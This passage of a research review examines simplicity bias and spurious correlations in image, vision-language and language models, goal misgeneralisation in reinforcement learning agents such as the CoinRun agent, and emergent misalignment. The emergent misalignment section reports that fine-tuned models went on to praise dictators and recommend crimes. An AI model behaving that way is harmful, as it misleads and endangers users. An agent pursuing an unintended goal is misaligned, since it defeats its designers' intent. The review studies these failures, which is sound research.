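A 3-slab feature x is 0 for negative examples and either −1 or 1 for positive ones. When training starts from random weights, the first gradient step gives x almost no weight, because the positive examples at −1 and 1 cancel out. Suppose instead that pretraining has produced a unit whose output z is −1 when x is 0, and 1 when x is −1 or 1. Then z equals the label y, so the average of y·z is 1, and fine-tuning can use the slab as easily as a linear feature.

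Pretraining also shortens the core feature's description, because the network no longer has to learn how to compute it. If the robust model in the invented example with three candidate models took 300 bits to describe instead of 1,100, the learner would stop using the spurious feature after about 1,300 examples instead of 6,700.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) builds a similar idea into its theory by assuming that a stronger pretrained model represents the task in fewer dimensions and partly separates the core features from the spurious ones. This assumption still needs evidence from real models.

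Pretraining can also make the spurious feature easier to learn, since a network pretrained on many photographs has learned features for grass as well as for cows. In Harshay Shah and colleagues' experiments, even networks that started from weights trained on the slabs learned to use the linear feature once it was available, so having already learned the core feature does not guarantee that a network will ignore the spurious one.

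The measurements on image networks are mixed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) measures how much accuracy falls after suppressing one kind of information in an image, such as colour, texture or shape. On ordinary photographs, networks trained from scratch relied more on colour and texture than networks pretrained on ImageNet. On medical images, pretraining increased reliance on shape for one data set (BloodMNIST) and on texture for another (PathMNIST).

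### Spurious features in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images, usually without fine-tuning for the task. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious features that such models had picked up in their general training. Out of 55,911 questions, they started with 11,225 that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out 194 errors that could stem from a spurious feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain even though the sun is visible.

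For each of these questions, the team generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept the question if one or more of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate on the images without the feature. This left 124 questions, on which they tested 15 models from 2025 and earlier.

| Model | The 124 original questions | Generated images with the spurious feature | Random questions from the same sources |
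|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o scored low because the team chose questions it had got wrong, but the other models evidently made many of the same mistakes. The gap between these scores and those on the random questions overstates the effect of the spurious features, since questions that GPT-4o got wrong are probably harder in other ways too.

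A prompt that warned GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still about chance. Fine-tuning helped more. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated images for some of the correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. In smaller networks, remedies for spurious features also usually reduce in-distribution accuracy.

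In 37% of the 124 cases, the wrong answer followed the most visually dominant object in the scene. Hermann and colleagues had found that a ResNet-18 relies more on features that cover more pixels, which could explain these cases. But the team did not measure the complexity of any feature, so the connection to simplicity is only an inference.

### Spurious features in language models

Language models can use the grammar of a question as a clue to its answer. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* with OLMo-2 models of three sizes, all pretrained on trillions of words and word fragments. They fine-tuned the models on 21,606 statements linking pairs of names, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each kind of link always appeared in its own grammatical template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They then put the same names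 into a template from a different subject area.

| Model size | Usual template | Usual template, words replaced by antonyms | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Replacing words with their opposites hardly mattered as long as the template stayed the same, while a new template cut accuracy by about half. Larger models were no more robust to the change of area, but accuracy on paraphrases within an area rose from 53% to 84% with model size.

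However, the experiment's design makes this reliance hard to avoid. The team deliberately worded every statement neutrally, as in "X has a fundamental association with Y", so the meaning of the words doesn't indicate whether Y should be a country or an author. Apart from the names, the template is the only clue. The experiment therefore shows that large pretrained models learn the template, but not that they prefer it to an equally predictive clue in the meaning.

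The team also tested models without this extra training. OLMo-2-7B's score for judging the mood of tweets fell from 85% to 48% when the template came from elsewhere. Its score for judging whether one sentence implies another fell less, from 61% to 46%, and the much larger Llama-4-Maverick's fell only from 84% to 81%. Reliance on templates therefore varies a lot between models and tasks.

Spurious associations in training text can also lead language models to make false statements. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that these errors are confident and consistent, that they persist in larger models, and that the usual detection methods miss them. This matches Harshay Shah and colleagues' warning that you can't tell from a network's confidence whether it relies on a simple feature.

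Other failures are less frequent. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, gave six language models 1,360 scenarios about cause and effect. The models treated a correlation as a cause in 0.9% to 17.3% of the scenarios (3.7% for GPT-5.2). The paper cites the 2020 work on simplicity bias as background but does not measure whether the correlational answer is simpler than the causal one. A direct test would vary the complexity of the spurious feature while keeping it equally predictive, as Qiu and colleagues did with stacked images.

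### Goal misgeneralisation

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. The training situations can be consistent with several different courses of behaviour, not just several different labels. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal.

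The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022). In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the team then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

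When the team made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, so it had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall. In a maze game, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests a preference for colour over shape.

Later work suggests that the CoinRun agent may not detect the coin at all. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, so it mostly picked up coins that happened to be on its path. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, retraining only the last layer would not help, because that layer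 would have no coin feature to use.

A pretrained language model can fail in a similar way without further training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. (The first author is Rohin Shah, not the Harshay Shah of the 2020 paper on simplicity bias.) In each dialogue, the computer asked for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluated an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

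It is unclear whether this was the simplest rule. "Ask exactly two questions" also fits all ten examples and seems at least as short as the rule Gopher followed. Rohin Shah and colleagues say that inductive bias and random effects determine which of several equally well-fitting rules a model follows, but they don't measure either.

Langosco and colleagues likewise only hypothesise that the learned goal is simpler. They cite Valle-Pérez and colleagues, but also offer a rival explanation, that the substitute goal may give more frequent feedback. In one of their mazes, an agent earns reward by opening chests and needs a key for each. An agent trained where keys are scarce learns to collect every key, even in mazes with more keys than chests. Keys come earlier and more often than rewards, so an agent could learn to value them even if "collect keys" were no simpler than "open chests".

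Another explanation does not rely on inductive bias. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that training in practice does not reach the optimum. If only 1% of training levels distinguish the two goals, and the reward per level is at most 1, pursuing the wrong goal lowers average reward by at most 0.01. They proved that training which tolerates a loss of that size can produce an agent that pursues either goal.

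Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how rare the levels that separate the goals can be before agents learn the wrong one. With ordinary training, agents in two of three maze games pursued the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels separated the goals, while 1% was enough in the third. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that replay the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In the game where a piece of cheese usually lies in the corner, these methods worked when only 1% of levels separated the goals. The methods need correct rewards on the separating levels, much as group-based remedies need examples on which the spurious feature fails.

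### A measurement of simplicity in an agent

The cheese game also provides a case in which researchers measured complexity. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, used an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. In the run they illustrate, the cheese lay in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing moves, developed in three stages:

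1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

They measured the complexity of each policy by its local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the set of weights that perform almost as well shrinks as the allowed difference in performance gets smaller. A simple policy has a low λ because many weight settings produce nearly the same result. At each transition, λ rose sharply while regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, fell.

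For an idealised Bayesian learner, their theory predicts a switch from a simple policy to a better but more complex one after n episodes, where

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret).

If the difference in complexity is 20 and the difference in regret is 0.05, the switch comes after about 3,200 episodes. If levels with the cheese outside the corner become ten times rarer, the difference in regret falls to about 0.005 and the switch comes after about 43,000 episodes. The theory therefore combines the effects of simplicity and rarity, as does Marty and colleagues' account of training set size.

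This is much better evidence than the intuition that "go to the corner" sounds simple. But the agent was a small network trained from scratch, and nobody has proved that ordinary training follows the idealised learner. Also, λ fell gradually during the third stage while the behaviour stayed the same, so λ depends on how the network implements a policy as well as on the policy itself.

### Emergent misalignment

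Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow set of training examples to unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the models went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes. They gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. Turner and colleagues later produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

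Training examples of bad medical advice fit at least two rules, "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice about everything". Held-out medical questions would not distinguish between them. The general rule is shorter to state because it has no condition. But it changes the pretrained model's answers on far more subjects, so it is not obviously the smaller change to the model.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the general and narrow solutions using measures of efficiency and stability. They found the general one much easier to achieve, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). This comparison is more than an after-the-fact explanation. However, a solution that training reaches easily is simple mainly in the sense that a network learns it readily. It need not have a shorter description or a simpler decision boundary.

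Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate changed during training, looking for a better-behaved solution. No run combined a similar or lower training loss with meaningfully better behaviour on other subjects. This is compatible with a general solution being easier to reach, but the runs may all have found the same solution.

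One rival explanation is that the model infers what kind of author would write such examples and imitates that author everywhere. Nadaf tested this by giving a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical answers after descriptions of the speaker as reckless or cautious, and recording how its internal signals differed. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the main directions of this difference already overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects.

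Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Removing random directions had no effect. Pretraining and later general training may therefore have made the broad change easy to learn by supplying a ready-made "reckless speaker" feature. But removing these directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour, so the test does not show that the model could have learned that behaviour without the broad change.

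Nadaf also tested whether the broad change might be easy because the loss hardly changes when the weights move in that direction. The loss curved about seven times as much along the persona directions in the weights as along random ones. So if the general solution is simpler, flatness of the loss is not the reason, at least in this model.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue instead that the bad behaviour spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. In 12 combinations of model and data set, they measured how far 822 prompts were from the training prompts in the original model's internal representation. The further a prompt was from the training prompts, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be (average correlation −0.73). They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest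 correlation, so the relation for single prompts is probably weaker.

They also reformatted the training data without changing its content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code, and this cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A simple rule such as "be harmful" would not obviously depend on format. The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar for models trained on medical and financial advice (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). This counts against one general solution shared by all the data sets.

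Two further explanations do not involve a preference for the general rule. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Minegishi and colleagues propose that features overlap inside the network, so strengthening one also strengthens others. The second explanation is that fine-tuning may erase some of a model's earlier safety training. In support of this, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted answers caused more.

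Minor properties of the data can also mislead researchers about how lasting the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) says that the reason for the broad generalisation "remains contested", partly because studies use different models and training set-ups. The comparison by Soligo and colleagues is evidence that training favours the general solution, but it does not establish that simplicity is the reason.
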